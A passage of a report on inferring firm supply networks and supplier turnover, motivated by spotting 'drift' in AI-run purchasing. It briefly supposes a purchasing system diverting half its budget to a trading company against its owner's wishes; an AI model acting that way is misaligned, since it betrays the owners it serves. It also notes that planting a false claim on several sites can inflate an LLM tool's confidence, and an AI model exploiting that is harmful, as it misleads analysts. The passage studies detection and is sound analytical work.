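- Network inference generates whole networks that agree with known totals, such as each firm's sales.

Text extraction gives the analyst a sentence to read and check. The other two methods produce only probabilities.

### Finding stated links in text

Early text extraction needed hand-labeled sentences. In one project that Mungo and colleagues review, a program learned to classify sentences from news and web pages as stating a supply link, ownership, or neither. It scored 0.72 on F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. Random guessing would have scored 0.38. A later version built on BERT, an early language model, reached 0.81.

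Large language models can do this without special training, and cheaply enough to read far more pages. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* applied OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to archived websites of semiconductor firms from 2015 to 2025. It started with more than 21,000 firms and ended with a network of about 1,300. In a check against pages that people had read, 88 percent of the pages the model flagged mentioned a business relationship, and the model found 70 percent of the pages that mentioned one.

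The researchers then compared their supply links with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. For the firms covered by both sources, the websites gave 1,692 links and the database gave 3,031, but only 380 appeared in both. The researchers conclude that 78 percent of their links are new. Some of these may be extraction errors, or links from different years, since the database goes back to 1996. The comparison also implies that the websites missed about 87 percent of the database's links, so neither source is close to complete.

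Reading whole web pages about the firms in a large country still takes a lot of computation. Fukada and Mizuno (2026), in *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, used only the short summaries that a search engine shows under each result. For each of 130,685 Chinese firms, they ran five searches, such as the firm's name plus "key customers", and had a language model extract the partners from the summaries. For listed firms, this produced 61,086 links, 9.3 times as many as in a database compiled from annual reports. In a sample of 100 firms, reading the full pages found about 20 times as many links as reading the summaries, but the model had to process 251 times as much text.

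Fukada and Mizuno sorted their links by type of source but did not measure how many were correct. When they kept only links from company websites, official sites and trusted financial news, 27,790 of the 61,086 remained. Company websites alone supported 327. The method finds more partners for firms that people write about. Huawei had 1,610 partners in the full network, while a supplier of plain steel brackets might have none because nobody has published anything about it. Fukada and Mizuno point out that two firms may trade even if the network shows no link between them.

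The newest systems choose their own searches. *Helicase* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of language-model agents. A planner breaks a question into smaller ones, search agents look for evidence, and other agents reason about the results and add them to a map. The planner then directs more searches at the least certain parts. When asked which Tesla components use lithium from Australian mines, the system built a map of 28 nodes and 45 links, running from the mines through refiners and battery makers to the finished products.

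Long and colleagues tested Helicase on 80 questions. On the 20 hardest, which required combining several obscure facts, its maps scored 0.85 on a weighted average of two F1 scores, one for companies and other items and one for the links between them. Two simpler search agents scored 0.32 and 0.39, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 without web access.

Helicase also gives each fact a confidence level, which Long and colleagues call calibrated. But the average confidence differed from the share of correct facts by 25 percentage points, as it would if confidence averaged 90 percent and 65 percent of the facts were correct.

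Repeated claims can make this worse. When a new search supports a fact, Helicase multiplies the fact's existing uncertainty by the uncertainty of that search. If three searches each have an uncertainty of 0.4, the result is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or about 94 percent confidence. This makes sense if the searches found independent evidence, but if all three found copies of one press release, confidence should have stayed at 60 percent. Long and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that someone could exploit it by planting a false claim on several websites. A company could invent a respectable customer this way, so the analyst should trace each link to its earliest source and count all its copies as one piece of evidence.

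Newer language models will probably read pages more accurately than the ones in these studies, but they still won't find a private contract that nobody has written about.

### Predicting whether two firms trade

Researchers first developed link prediction to recommend new business partners. In an early Japanese study, Mori and colleagues trained a program on about 30,000 manufacturers to suggest suitable customers and suppliers. A high score for two firms that had never traded was useful for that purpose, but it is an error when the goal is to map existing links. The method identifies pairs of firms that would make plausible partners, and many of these pairs never do business.

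The usual approach starts with a table that has one row for each pair of firms. The columns might give the seller's and buyer's industries, both firms' sales and the distance between them, and the last column shows whether the pair trades. A program learns from the pairs whose status is known, then scores how likely each other pair is to trade.

Known links in the network can also help predict missing ones. One study of suppliers to Jaguar, Saab and Volvo used hand-designed measures, such as the overlap between what one firm makes and what another buys. A later study by some of the same researchers replaced these with a graph neural network, a program that learns directly from the pattern of links. For each pair, the program describes the two firms and their known partners with lists of numbers, then combines each firm's numbers with those of its partners over several rounds. It averages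 the results and converts them into a probability that the pair trades. This improves accuracy but makes it hard to explain why a pair scored highly. The program also has little information to use if a private company has no partners on record.

*InterCorpRel-LLM* (2025) gives a language model similar information as text. The prompt describes two companies and lists their known suppliers and customers, and the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether the first supplies the second. This is less useful than a score, because an analyst cannot rank the answers and check the most likely links first.

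Researchers often evaluate these programs by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen pair of firms that trade gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that don't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the car industry, the hand-designed measures reached about 0.8 and the graph neural network about 0.95. Mungo and colleagues also report 0.91 to 0.95 for a program that used only firms' sales, industry and location.

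Those scores come from testing a program on the same dataset it was trained on. When Mungo and others trained their program on some countries in FactSet and tested it on another, AUROC stayed above 0.75. When they trained it on FactSet and tested it on Ecuador's tax records, or the reverse, performance fell much further. FactSet mainly covers large firms in rich countries, while the tax records include small firms in a developing economy. Outsiders face a similar mismatch if they train a program on listed companies and use it to find the suppliers of a small private one.

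### Why a high AUROC can mislead

A network of 1,000 firms has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible links, because each firm could sell to every other firm. Suppose 10,000 of these links are real, and a program finds 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the pairs that have no link. A program with an AUROC of about 0.95 could produce these results.

It would find 8,000 real links, but it would also flag 5 percent of the 989,000 pairs that do not trade, which is 49,450 false links. About 14 percent of its 57,450 flagged links would be real.

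This problem may not show up in published tests because researchers usually discard most of the pairs that do not trade, which makes training easier. The next table shows the same two error rates applied to three sets of pairs.

| Pairs tested | Real links found | False links flagged | Share of flagged links that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real links and 10,000 other pairs | 8,000 | 500 | 94% |
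| All pairs among 1,000 firms, with 10 suppliers each | 8,000 | 49,450 | 14% |
| All pairs among 100,000 firms, with 40 suppliers each | 3.2 million | 500 million | 0.6% |

AUROC is the same in every row because it does not depend on how rare real links are, which is why Mungo and colleagues prefer it for comparing studies. But an analyst who wants to know how likely a flagged link is to be real needs the precision, measured on a realistic mix of pairs. A precision-recall curve shows how precision changes as the program finds more of the real links. Mungo and colleagues advise reporting the area under this curve together with the ratio of real links to other pairs, because the area depends heavily on that ratio.

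A stricter threshold helps. If the program found only 30 percent of the real links among the 1,000 firms but wrongly flagged just 0.1 percent of the other pairs, about 75 percent of its flagged links would be real. The analyst would have a much shorter list but would miss 7,000 real links. Even then, a predicted link is only a lead. The analyst can use it to choose which supplier's annual report to read next, but should not add the partner to the map until a record confirms the link.

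### The least committed network

Network inference usually relies on maximum entropy, the principle of fixing what is known and assuming as little as possible about the rest. Ialongo, de Valk and colleagues (2021) set out the derivation in *Reconstructing firm-level interactions*.

The analyst assigns a probability P(G) to every possible network G among the firms. The entropy of these probabilities, S = −Σ P(G) ln P(G), is larger when the probability is spread more evenly. The analyst chooses the probabilities that make S as large as possible while matching the known facts on average. If there are nine possible links and the only known fact is that four exist on average, every link gets a probability of 4/9, because nothing justifies favoring one over another.

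If the analyst also knows how many customers and suppliers each firm has, maximizing S gives each seller i a number x_i and each buyer j a number y_j. A network with a link from i to j is x_i y_j times as probable as the same network without it. The odds of the link are therefore x_i y_j to 1, whatever other links exist, and its probability is x_i y_j / (1 + x_i y_j).

Outsiders rarely know how many partners a firm has, so they need one more assumption. They take x_i to be proportional to the seller's sales, s_i, and y_j to be proportional to the buyer's purchases, d_j. This gives the standard formula:

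p_ij = z s_i d_j / (1 + z s_i d_j)

The number z is the same for every pair. The analyst adjusts it until the probabilities add up to the expected number of links, which must come from another source, such as the average in countries with complete tax records. Under the formula, doubling a seller's sales doubles the odds that it supplies any given buyer. Ialongo and colleagues found that this holds on average in Dutch data, but that firms of the same size differ in their number of partners much more than the formula predicts.

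In this example, three sellers and three buyers have four links between them. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and z is 0.0423. For the frame factory and the large bicycle maker, z s_i d_j is 0.0423 × 6 × 8 = 2.03, so the probability of a link is 2.03/3.03, or 67 percent. The last column of the table adds information about industries.

| Seller (sales) | Buyer (purchases) | Probability from size alone | Probability with industry spending |
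|---|---|---|---|
| Frame factory (6) | Large bicycle maker (8) | 67% | 95% |
| Frame factory (6) | Small bicycle maker (1) | 20% | 69% |
| Frame factory (6) | Bakery (6) | 60% | 0% |
| Tire company (3) | Large bicycle maker (8) | 50% | 90% |
| Tire company (3) | Small bicycle maker (1) | 11% | 53% |
| Tire company (3) | Bakery (6) | 43% | 0% |
| Flour mill (6) | Large bicycle maker (8) | 67% | 0% |
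| Flour mill (6) | Small bicycle maker (1) | 20% | 0% |
| Flour mill (6) | Bakery (6) | 60% | 93% |

A formula based on size alone makes the frame factory three times as likely to supply the bakery as to supply the small bicycle maker. The formula was first used for banks, where every link is a loan and size is a reasonable guide. It fails for supply chains because firms buy particular products.

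### Adding industries

Ialongo and colleagues corrected this by replacing the buyer's total purchases with the amount it spends on the seller's industry. In the example, the bicycle makers spend all their money on bicycle parts. The bakery spends all of its money on flour, so its probability of buying frames is zero. This leaves only five possible pairs for the four expected links, which raises z to 0.375. The frame factory's probability of supplying the large bicycle maker becomes 18/19, or 95 percent.

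The formula gives the flour mill's link to the bakery a probability of 93 percent, but the bakery is the mill's only possible customer, so the link must exist if the sales figure is right. This weakness remains because the formula fits the total number of links on average and does not ensure that each firm has a customer.

Ialongo and colleagues tested the method on payments between business customers at each of two Dutch banks in 2019. Each bank's network had roughly 100,000 firms and a million links. When firms were sorted into about 900 industries, the finest level, they bought from fewer than ten industries on average, so the industry term ruled out most pairs. The fit improved with finer industries but was much worse when the researchers shuffled the industry labels, so the improvement came from real information about who buys what, not just from a more flexible formula. The researchers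 still say that the method cannot be expected to reproduce a firm's exact partners.

The banks could see how much each customer spent on each industry, but outsiders usually cannot. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate this spending from an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other. If bicycle makers together spend 60 percent of their input budget on metal parts, the method assumes that each bicycle maker does. It therefore assigns $600,000 of metal parts to a bicycle maker with $1 million of purchases, even one that makes carbon-fiber bicycles.

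### Accurate industries, inaccurate firms

In *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction*, Devetak and Mandel (2026) tested what an outsider could achieve with a public input-output table. They multiplied z s_i d_j by the total flow from the seller's industry to the buyer's, and compared the results with Hungarian tax records from 2021. Their best method generates a set of links, then repeatedly adjusts the transaction values to match each firm's sales and purchases and the flows between industries.

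Adding industry data cut the total error in the flows between industries from 91 percent of all the money in the network to 4.1 percent. The method had those flows as a target, so the result mainly confirms that the adjustment works.

The reconstructions did not target features of individual firms and reproduced them poorly. In real networks, firms with higher sales tend to have clearly more customers, but in the reconstruction with the best industry fit, customer numbers barely rose with sales. Devetak and Mandel also ranked firms by how much of the economy's output would be lost if each one failed. Their networks recovered only about a third of the 100 most important firms and almost none of the top ten.

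Fessina and colleagues had more success in Ecuador, where two of their models identified seven of the ten most important firms. Devetak and Mandel attribute the difference partly to the industry flows, which in Ecuador were added up from the same firm records that the researchers were trying to reconstruct. Devetak and Mandel used an OECD table instead, and an outsider would also have to work without flows built from the firm records. The Ecuadorian models still gave well-connected firms too many partners and poorly connected firms too few.

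Estimated transaction values have a similar weakness. In *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information*, Bacilieri and Austudillo-Estevez (2023) took the largest firms in Ecuador's tax data and deleted 96 percent of the links between them to imitate the gaps in FactSet. They then estimated the values of the remaining links. The estimates matched the overall spread of values reasonably well but were poor for individual links. An analyst could use such estimates to judge how common million-dollar contracts are, but not what the bicycle company pays for frames.

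Some researchers build plausible networks instead of trying to find the real links. In *Multi-scale reconstruction of large supply networks*, Ialongo, Bangma and colleagues (2024) seek a set of networks that behave like the real one, partly because the real one may soon change. In *Synthetic supply networks*, Ng, Mungo and colleagues (2026) generate 100,000 artificial firms whose links match published statistics and an input-output table. These networks are useful for studying how a shortage spreads through an economy, where it may not matter which of two similar factories supplies a shop.

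This matters a great deal for detecting drift. Suppose the bicycle company's purchasing system has started sending half its budget to a trading company for no reason its owner would accept. If no record shows this, a reconstruction will fill the gap with a bicycle company's typical suppliers, such as ordinary frame and tire makers, and the estimated map will look most normal where the analyst has the least information.

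### Using the typical network as a baseline

Reconstruction is more useful when the analyst has already observed a link and wants to know how unusual it is. The method estimates the typical pattern of links, and the analyst checks how far the observed link departs from it.

A low estimated probability is only weak evidence against a link. If 100,000 firms have 40 suppliers each, the average probability that one particular firm supplies another is 0.04 percent, so nearly every real link gets a low estimate. The analyst should instead add up the probabilities for a group of possible partners.

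For example, a baseline might give the bicycle company an expected 0.2 suppliers among general trading companies in Hong Kong. If many small probabilities make up that total and the links are independent, there is an 18 percent chance of at least one such supplier, so finding one is unremarkable. The chance of three or more is about 0.1 percent. Finding three would deserve a closer look, but an analyst who checked 1,000 similar firms should expect about one such result by chance. Real links also tend to come in clusters, for example when one trader recommends another, so the true chance of three or more is probably higher.

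The semiconductor study compared its results with a baseline. The websites and S&P Capital IQ had 380 links in common, but this could have been only because both sources list many partners for famous firms. To test this, the researchers shuffled the links in both networks many times while keeping each firm's number of suppliers and customers the same. The real overlap was 23 standard deviations above the average in the shuffled networks. It was also far above chance among the less connected firms, so a few famous firms do not explain it.

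Keeping each firm's observed number of partners also helps when records are incomplete. A firm that publishes a lot will have more visible links than a secretive firm of the same size. With a baseline built only from sales and purchases, that difference in publicity would look like a difference in behavior.

The analyst also has to exclude the link being tested from the baseline. Devetak and Mandel suggest setting the probability of known links to 1. This is sensible for filling gaps, but in a test for unusual links it would make every observed link look certain, so none would look unusual.

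In Ng and colleagues' synthetic network, less than 1 percent of links run in both directions, compared with 3 to 5 percent in real networks. Its firms also form fewer tight clusters than real firms do. An analyst who used this network as a baseline would find ordinary two-way trade suspicious, a serious problem when searching for circular deals.

All these baselines come from firms run by people, so an AI-run company that faithfully picks the fastest suppliers for its owners could look unusual against them. Other AI-run companies in the same business would make a fairer baseline, but there are too few of them. For now, a surprising link is a reason to look for ordinary explanations, especially since drift may be rare.

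## How quickly firms ordinarily change suppliers and customers

If 16 of a company's 40 suppliers disappear within a year, an outsider needs to know how many a similar company would ordinarily lose in that time. An estimate of the firm's typical partners does not show this. Published estimates of the share of trading links that end in a year range from about 6 percent to almost 60 percent. Much of that gap comes from how researchers define a link, so the analyst has to choose a baseline carefully.

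### Hungary's tax records

The most detailed measurements come from Hungary. *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm level* (Reisch, Borsos and Thurner, 2026) uses monthly value-added tax (VAT) records from 2014 to 2022, covering 711,248 companies and 38,644,400 connections. The analysis leaves out 2014 because that year's data were poor.

Between 2015 and 2017, about 25 percent of firms left the network each year, and new firms equal to 28 percent of the previous year's total joined. On average, 55 percent of the links present in one year were gone the next. New links equal to 61 percent of the previous year's total were added, so the network grew slightly.

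Reisch and colleagues also report that the average link has a half-life of 13 months, which does not quite fit the 55 percent. A 13-month half-life means that fewer than half the links end within 12 months, or about 47 percent at a constant rate of loss. Their monthly loss rate of 4.6 percent doesn't explain the difference, because it appears to be 55 divided by 12, and losing 4.6 percent of the remaining links each month would add up to only 43 percent in a year. A safer estimate is that roughly half the links disappeared within a year.

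Some of the companies behind those links were probably still trading. In those years, a firm had to report a supplier only if the VAT on its purchases from that supplier passed 1 million forint in the reporting period, so a supplier that sold slightly less than before could drop out of the data. Reisch and colleagues found that 25 percent of firms left the data each year, but they cite ordinary exit rates of only 8 to 13 percent. Many of the missing firms may have stayed in business but fallen below the threshold or stopped filing monthly.

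Small firms lose partners much faster than large ones. The firms that bought least lost around 90 percent of their suppliers in a year, compared with about 30 percent for the firms that bought most, according to the supplement to an earlier version of Reisch, Borsos and Thurner's preprint *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level* (2025).

### The links that last

Many links in tax records are one-off purchases. To study lasting relationships, Reisch and colleagues counted a link only if the two firms had at least three transactions within six consecutive months. This removed 77.9 percent of the links but only 18.5 percent of the value of purchases.

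They then took all the lasting links that existed in January 2017 and checked how many remained in each later month. The decline fitted a constant loss of 2.1 percent a month. The raw counts give a similar rate, with about 607 of some 28,200 links ending in an average month of 2017. If 97.9 percent of links survive each month, 77.5 percent survive a year (0.979^12). At that rate, half the links would have ended after about 33 months.

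The filter also removes some stable relationships. A supplier that delivers every three months has only two transactions in any six-month period, so the filter would exclude it even after ten years of regular orders.

Links of higher value survive longer. Reisch and colleagues estimated monthly survival for links of different values, and the last column compounds their estimates over 12 months.

| Value of the link | Survive a month | Survive a year |
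|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 61.4% | 0.3% |
| 20th percentile | 96.5% | 65% |
| Median | 96.8% | 68% |
| Highest | 98.8% | 87% |

Nearly all the improvement comes in the bottom fifth. Above that, a much larger contract is only a little safer. The median link falls below the overall figure of 77.5 percent, so that figure may be too high for a typical supplier.

The estimates for individual industries are less dependable. The paper describes farming links as more stable than average, but the preprint's supplement lists them among the least stable, and its table gives identical survival rates for 2017 and 2019. The broader pattern, that links between manufacturers last longer than those involving service firms, also appears in the preprint's separate figures for yearly turnover.

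### Other countries, other definitions

Chilean tax records give results close to the Hungarian ones. The reporting firms, which produce about 80 percent of the economy's value added, list all their business customers and suppliers with the yearly value of each relationship. Huneeus (2018), in *Production Network Dynamics and the Propagation of Shocks*, found that the median firm kept 41 percent of its suppliers from one year to the next, and that those suppliers accounted for 65 percent of its spending.

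In Belgium, a supplier must report every business customer that buys at least €250 of goods or services from it in a year. Dhyne, Duprez and Komatsu (2023), in *The Belgian business-to-business transactions dataset 2002-2021*, say the resulting network has a high churn rate. According to Huneeus, a larger share of links survives in Belgium than in Chile, but the shares are about equal when links are weighted by value.

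Firms in Japan appear to lose suppliers much more slowly. Saito, Tong and Wongkaew (2026), in *Inter-firm Network Dynamics of Production during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, followed about 1.8 million firms in a credit-rating agency's records and found that firms lost only 6 to 8 percent of their suppliers a year. Mizuno, Souma and Watanabe (2014), in *The Structure and Evolution of Buyer-Supplier Networks*, found a loss of about 7 percent in another agency's data, which list up to 60 partners for each firm.

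Japanese business relationships may be unusually stable, but these records probably exaggerate that stability. In Mizuno and colleagues' data, about 95 percent of firms reported exactly the same number of suppliers as the year before, although the median firm had 20. It seems more likely that many firms, or the agency, repeated an old answer than that so few firms gained or lost a supplier.

For American imports, the available figures come from a company that sells shipping data. Kirchner's *Did COVID permanently raise supplier turnover among large US importers?* (2026) counts a supplier as active if its name appears on at least one bill of lading in a year. Nine large importers lost an average of 51 percent of their suppliers a year between 2014 and 2019. The rates ranged from 32 percent at IKEA to 86 percent at Nike, whose figure is based on a single pair of years.

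US company filings suggest a lower rate. The links Cohen and Frazzini found in them lasted 2.7 years on average, which corresponds to about 37 percent ending each year.

| Data | When a link exists | Share ending in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, tax records, 2015–2017 | VAT on the purchases passes the threshold | 55% |
| Hungary, lasting links, 2017 | Three transactions within six months | 22.5% |
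| Chile, tax records, 2011 | The firms report trade that year | 59% of suppliers, or 35% by value |
| Japan, credit agency, 2015–2023 | The agency lists the relationship | 6–8% of suppliers |
| Japan, credit agency, 2008–2009 | A firm names the other among up to 60 partners | 7% |
| US, shipping records, 2014–2019 | The supplier's name is on at least one bill | 51% of suppliers |
| US, company filings, 1980–2004 | A supplier reports a major customer | About 37% |

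### Why the rates differ

A reporting threshold can raise or lower the measured rate of turnover. It creates false departures when a continuing partner falls below it, but it also excludes the smallest links, which are the most likely to end. After Hungary removed its threshold in mid-2020, the monthly loss of lasting links rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent. At those monthly rates, the share of links surviving a year would fall from 79 to 66 percent. The pandemic was already under way, so the rule change may not explain the whole increase.

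Irregular orders matter even more. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* uses a looser filter on Hungarian data for 2019, keeping only pairs of firms that traded in at least two quarters. That cut the number of links from about 2 million to 1.1 million but the value of trade by only about 10 percent. Most occasional suppliers are unimportant to the buyer, which is also why the Chilean loss rate is so much lower by value than by number. An analyst looking for drift should calculate the rate both with and without occasional suppliers, because these filters would remove a single large payment to an unfamiliar company.

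Studies also differ in how they treat closures. The Hungarian figure of 55 percent includes links that ended because one of the firms left the network. Saito and colleagues studied only firms that operated in both years, so their rate more closely measures decisions to change partners. A supplier's bankruptcy ends its links with customers even if they wanted to keep buying from it, so an analyst studying a purchasing system's decisions should first exclude such cases.

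A coarser definition makes trade look more stable. Huneeus could not see individual foreign suppliers, so he tracked each combination of a product and a country. The median firm kept 71 percent of these combinations. If the bicycle company switched from one Taiwanese frame factory to another, this measure would show no change.

The US shipping figures have the opposite problem, since different spellings of a supplier's name count as different suppliers. Kirchner also excluded 2017 for Walmart, because a gap in the company's recorded names would have looked like a mass departure of suppliers. Some real partners also ship too infrequently to appear every year.

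Even accurately measured turnover is not in itself a sign of trouble, since a company that never changed suppliers would miss better ones. In *Consumer Surplus from Suppliers*, Baqaee, Burstein and colleagues (2023) estimate from Belgian data that gaining and losing suppliers plausibly accounts for about half of productivity growth.

### Shocks that affect many firms

In Japan, the COVID-19 pandemic at first made firms less likely to drop their suppliers. The share of supplier links that ended fell from 6.2 percent between 2018 and 2019 to 5.6 percent between 2020 and 2021. It rose to 7.6 percent the following year, then fell to 6.5 percent. Saito and colleagues suggest that travel restrictions and uncertainty made it hard to find and check new partners, so firms put off changes until conditions improved.

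An analyst who compared a Japanese firm's losses in those two consecutive years would therefore see an increase of about a third, even if the firm had only followed the general pattern. The pattern also differed between countries and types of data. Kirchner cites earlier research that found many trading relationships ended when US imports collapsed in 2020. Kirchner's own figures show no lasting increase in turnover afterwards. The nine importers studied had an average yearly loss of 48 percent between 2020 and 2025, compared with 51 percent before. But this comparison leaves out the change from 2019 to 2020, and nine large companies cannot represent all American importers.

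Tariffs raise the cost of buying from abroad, so Huneeus's work on import prices gives some idea of their effects. He calculated how much each Chilean firm's import prices should have changed, given which products it had bought from which countries and how those countries' export prices had moved elsewhere. A large increase (one standard deviation) was followed by a rise in the number of domestic suppliers of 5 percent after one year and 10 percent after three. Import price changes smaller than the median had little clear effect on the number of partners, while larger ones had a strong effect.

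Applying this to the American tariffs of 2018–2019 and 2025–2026 is an extrapolation, because buyers may expect a political decision such as a tariff to be reversed. If firms responded similarly, the smallest tariff increases would have changed few relationships, and the largest would have kept causing changes for several years. A company that dropped a Chinese supplier in 2021 could still have been reacting to a tariff from 2018.

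The best way to avoid mistaking a common shock for a change specific to one firm is to compare the firm with similar firms in the same year. Suppose importers of bicycle parts normally lose 22.5 percent of their suppliers a year but lose 35 percent after a new tariff. An importer with 40 suppliers should then expect to lose 14 instead of 9, and losing 16 would be unremarkable.

### A firm with 40 suppliers

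The same number of supplier departures can seem unusually high or unusually low, depending on the baseline. If a firm has n suppliers and each has a probability q of leaving within a year, the expected number of departures is nq. If the suppliers leave independently of one another, the standard deviation is √(nq(1 − q)), and the actual number should be within about two standard deviations of nq in roughly 95 percent of years.

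If a firm has 40 suppliers and its links survive at the 77.5 percent rate of Hungary's lasting links, q is 0.225 and the firm should lose 40 × 0.225 = 9 suppliers. The standard deviation is 2.6, so losing 4 to 14 suppliers would be ordinary (within two standard deviations). At the 45 percent survival rate of all Hungarian links, q is 0.55 and the firm should lose 22 suppliers, with an ordinary range of 16 to 28.

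Suppose the firm lost 16. Under the first baseline, the chance of losing 16 or more is about 1 percent, so the analyst might start looking for a cause. Under the second, the chance of losing 16 or fewer is about 4 percent, so the firm looks unusually loyal.

Both calculations assume that suppliers leave independently of one another, which is rarely true. A company that stops making children's bicycles may drop its suppliers of small wheels, small saddles and training wheels in the same month. A company can also lose several suppliers in one region because of an earthquake or a new tariff.

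Suppose the 40 suppliers form ten groups of four, and each group stays or leaves together. The expected number of suppliers lost does not change, but its standard deviation doubles.

| Yearly survival | Expected losses | Ordinary range, independent departures | Ordinary range, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5% | 9 | 4–14 | 0–19 |
| 45% | 22 | 16–28 | 10–34 |

A loss of 16 is now ordinary on both baselines. Complete dependence within groups is an extreme case, but weak dependence across all suppliers has the same effect. If the average correlation between two suppliers' departures is ρ, the variance is nq(1 − q) multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 40 suppliers, a correlation of 0.08 roughly quadruples the variance and so roughly doubles the standard deviation.

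Mizuno and colleagues found evidence of such clustering in Japan. If firms gained and lost customers independently, the yearly percentage change in the number of customers should vary less for firms that have more of them, just as the share of heads varies less in 1,000 coin tosses than in 10. In their data, the variation was about the same across most of the range of customer numbers. Their test used the net change in reported totals, so it does not separate customers lost from customers gained, but it suggests that having many partners protects a firm less against a bad year than the simple formula implies.

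### Choosing a baseline

The comparison firms should resemble the firm in question in the ways that affect turnover most:

1. Use the same data source and the same definition of a link. A Japanese rate of 7 percent would make almost any American importer look erratic if the analyst measured its losses from bills of lading.
2. Choose firms in the same industry. *Analyzing the coevolution of interorganizational networks and organizational performance* reports that, among Japan's 100 largest car-industry firms, only 38 of 426 supply links ended between 2006 and 2011. (Six firms were missing from the later data, and the study treated their links as unchanged.) A construction company that lost 9 percent of its suppliers in five years would be remarkable.
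3. Match the size of the firms, since the smallest Hungarian buyers lost suppliers about three times as fast as the largest.
4. Separate the links by value and regularity. If 32 of the 40 suppliers are regular ones with a 22.5 percent chance of leaving, and the other eight are occasional ones with a 90 percent chance, the expected loss is 7.2 + 7.2, or about 14.
5. Compare the same period, so that a pandemic, a tariff or a change in reporting rules affects every firm in the group.

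With enough comparison firms, the analyst can count how often large losses occur instead of using the formula for the standard deviation. If 200 similar firms each had about 40 suppliers and 30 of those firms lost 16 or more that year, the observed frequency is 15 percent, which already reflects whatever clustering is common in the industry. Each added condition for selecting comparison firms makes them more alike but leaves fewer of them. When only a handful remain, it is better to relax the least important condition than to rely on so few.

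The firm's own history is a useful second baseline, particularly if an AI system took over purchasing on a known date. But an increase in turnover after that date could have an innocent cause. Huneeus attributes the slow response of Chilean firms to the cost of changing partners, and Saito and colleagues found that turnover held up better during the pandemic among Japanese firms with many information-technology specialists. If software makes suppliers easier to find and compare, an AI purchasing system that serves its owners well may replace suppliers more often than the people who did the job before it. No study in this group measured AI-run firms, so the size of that effect is unknown.

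## Checking trade flows for a new intermediary

A new supplier in a company's records may be an intermediary between the company and its old supplier. If a Hong Kong trading company replaces the Taiwanese factory in the bicycle company's import records, the frames could still come from the same factory. To find out whether the source has changed, an analyst can start with national trade statistics and then look for individual shipments.

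### Mirror statistics

Most international trade is officially recorded twice, by the exporting country and by the importing country. Mirror statistics compare the two records for the same product and period. If Hong Kong records $10 million of television exports to China, and China records only $7 million of television imports from Hong Kong, $3 million is missing from China's records. Smuggling could explain the gap, but the two figures rarely match even when traders report honestly.

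In 2016, for example, Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China, while China recorded $27.3 billion of exports to Canada. The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019) examines the $21.3 billion difference. About $20.6 billion of Canada's Chinese imports had come through third countries, mainly the United States. Canada recorded these goods by country of origin, but China may have recorded the third country as their destination. Indirect trade could therefore explain nearly the whole gap.

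The UN guide and a British government guide, *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries* (2023), describe the usual innocent causes:

- Freight and insurance: import values usually include the cost of getting the goods to the border, and export values do not, so the importer's figure should be slightly higher.
- Timing: goods that leave in December and arrive in January count in different years.
- Re-exports: a country may count everything it sends abroad as its exports, while the buyer's country credits the goods to wherever they were made.
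- Product codes: the exporter and importer may classify the same goods differently, which creates gaps for individual products but leaves the total unchanged.
- Confidentiality: one country may hide a product's figures at a trader's request while its partner publishes them.

Prices can also rise in transit. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the two leading explanations in the literature for the gap between US and Chinese trade figures are changes in the declared value between departure and arrival, and different treatment of goods that pass through places such as Hong Kong.

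An analyst should allow for all of these before suspecting a false value, product code or country of origin. The direction of the gap helps a little, because freight makes the importer's figure larger and so can't explain imports that fall short of the partner's exports.

### Gaps that grow with the tax

*Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) tests whether the gap is wider for products with higher import taxes. This avoids many of the innocent explanations, since there is no obvious reason for honest recording errors to vary with the tax rate.

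"Tax Rates and Tax Evasion" compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong for 1,663 products in 1998. It estimated how the logarithm of the ratio of exports to imports varied across products with China's tariff plus value-added tax. Each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a ratio about 3 percent higher, so a product taxed 10 points more than another would have a ratio about 34 percent higher.

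Hong Kong's re-exports to China were worth more than five times its direct exports in the sample, and Chinese customs seems to have counted some of the re-exports as Hong Kong goods. On average, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded direct exports to China. But the same tax applied to re-exports and direct exports, so this misclassification should not have been more common for highly taxed products.

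Much of the evasion seems to have involved false product codes. The gap was wider when importers could declare a similar product with a lower tax. In 1996, for example, tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, the 64 percent difference shrank to about 3 percent.

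*Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2008) examined intermediaries directly by calculating how much of each product exported from 29 countries to China between 1996 and 2001 went through Hong Kong. Goods paid the same Chinese tariff whether they came directly or through Hong Kong, so the detour offered no legal tariff saving. Yet each additional percentage point of tariff was associated with a 0.29-point increase in the share sent through Hong Kong. There was no such relationship among products that almost always entered China tariff-free.

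At the average tariff of 19 percent, this estimate of 0.29 implies that evasion accounted for 5.5 percentage points of the 23 percent of trade that went through Hong Kong, or about a quarter of the indirect trade. When Fisman and colleagues compared each product only with itself over time, the estimate fell to 0.11, which would reduce evasion to about 9 percent of the indirect trade. On either estimate, most of the goods that went through Hong Kong did so for other reasons.

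### Rerouting under US tariffs

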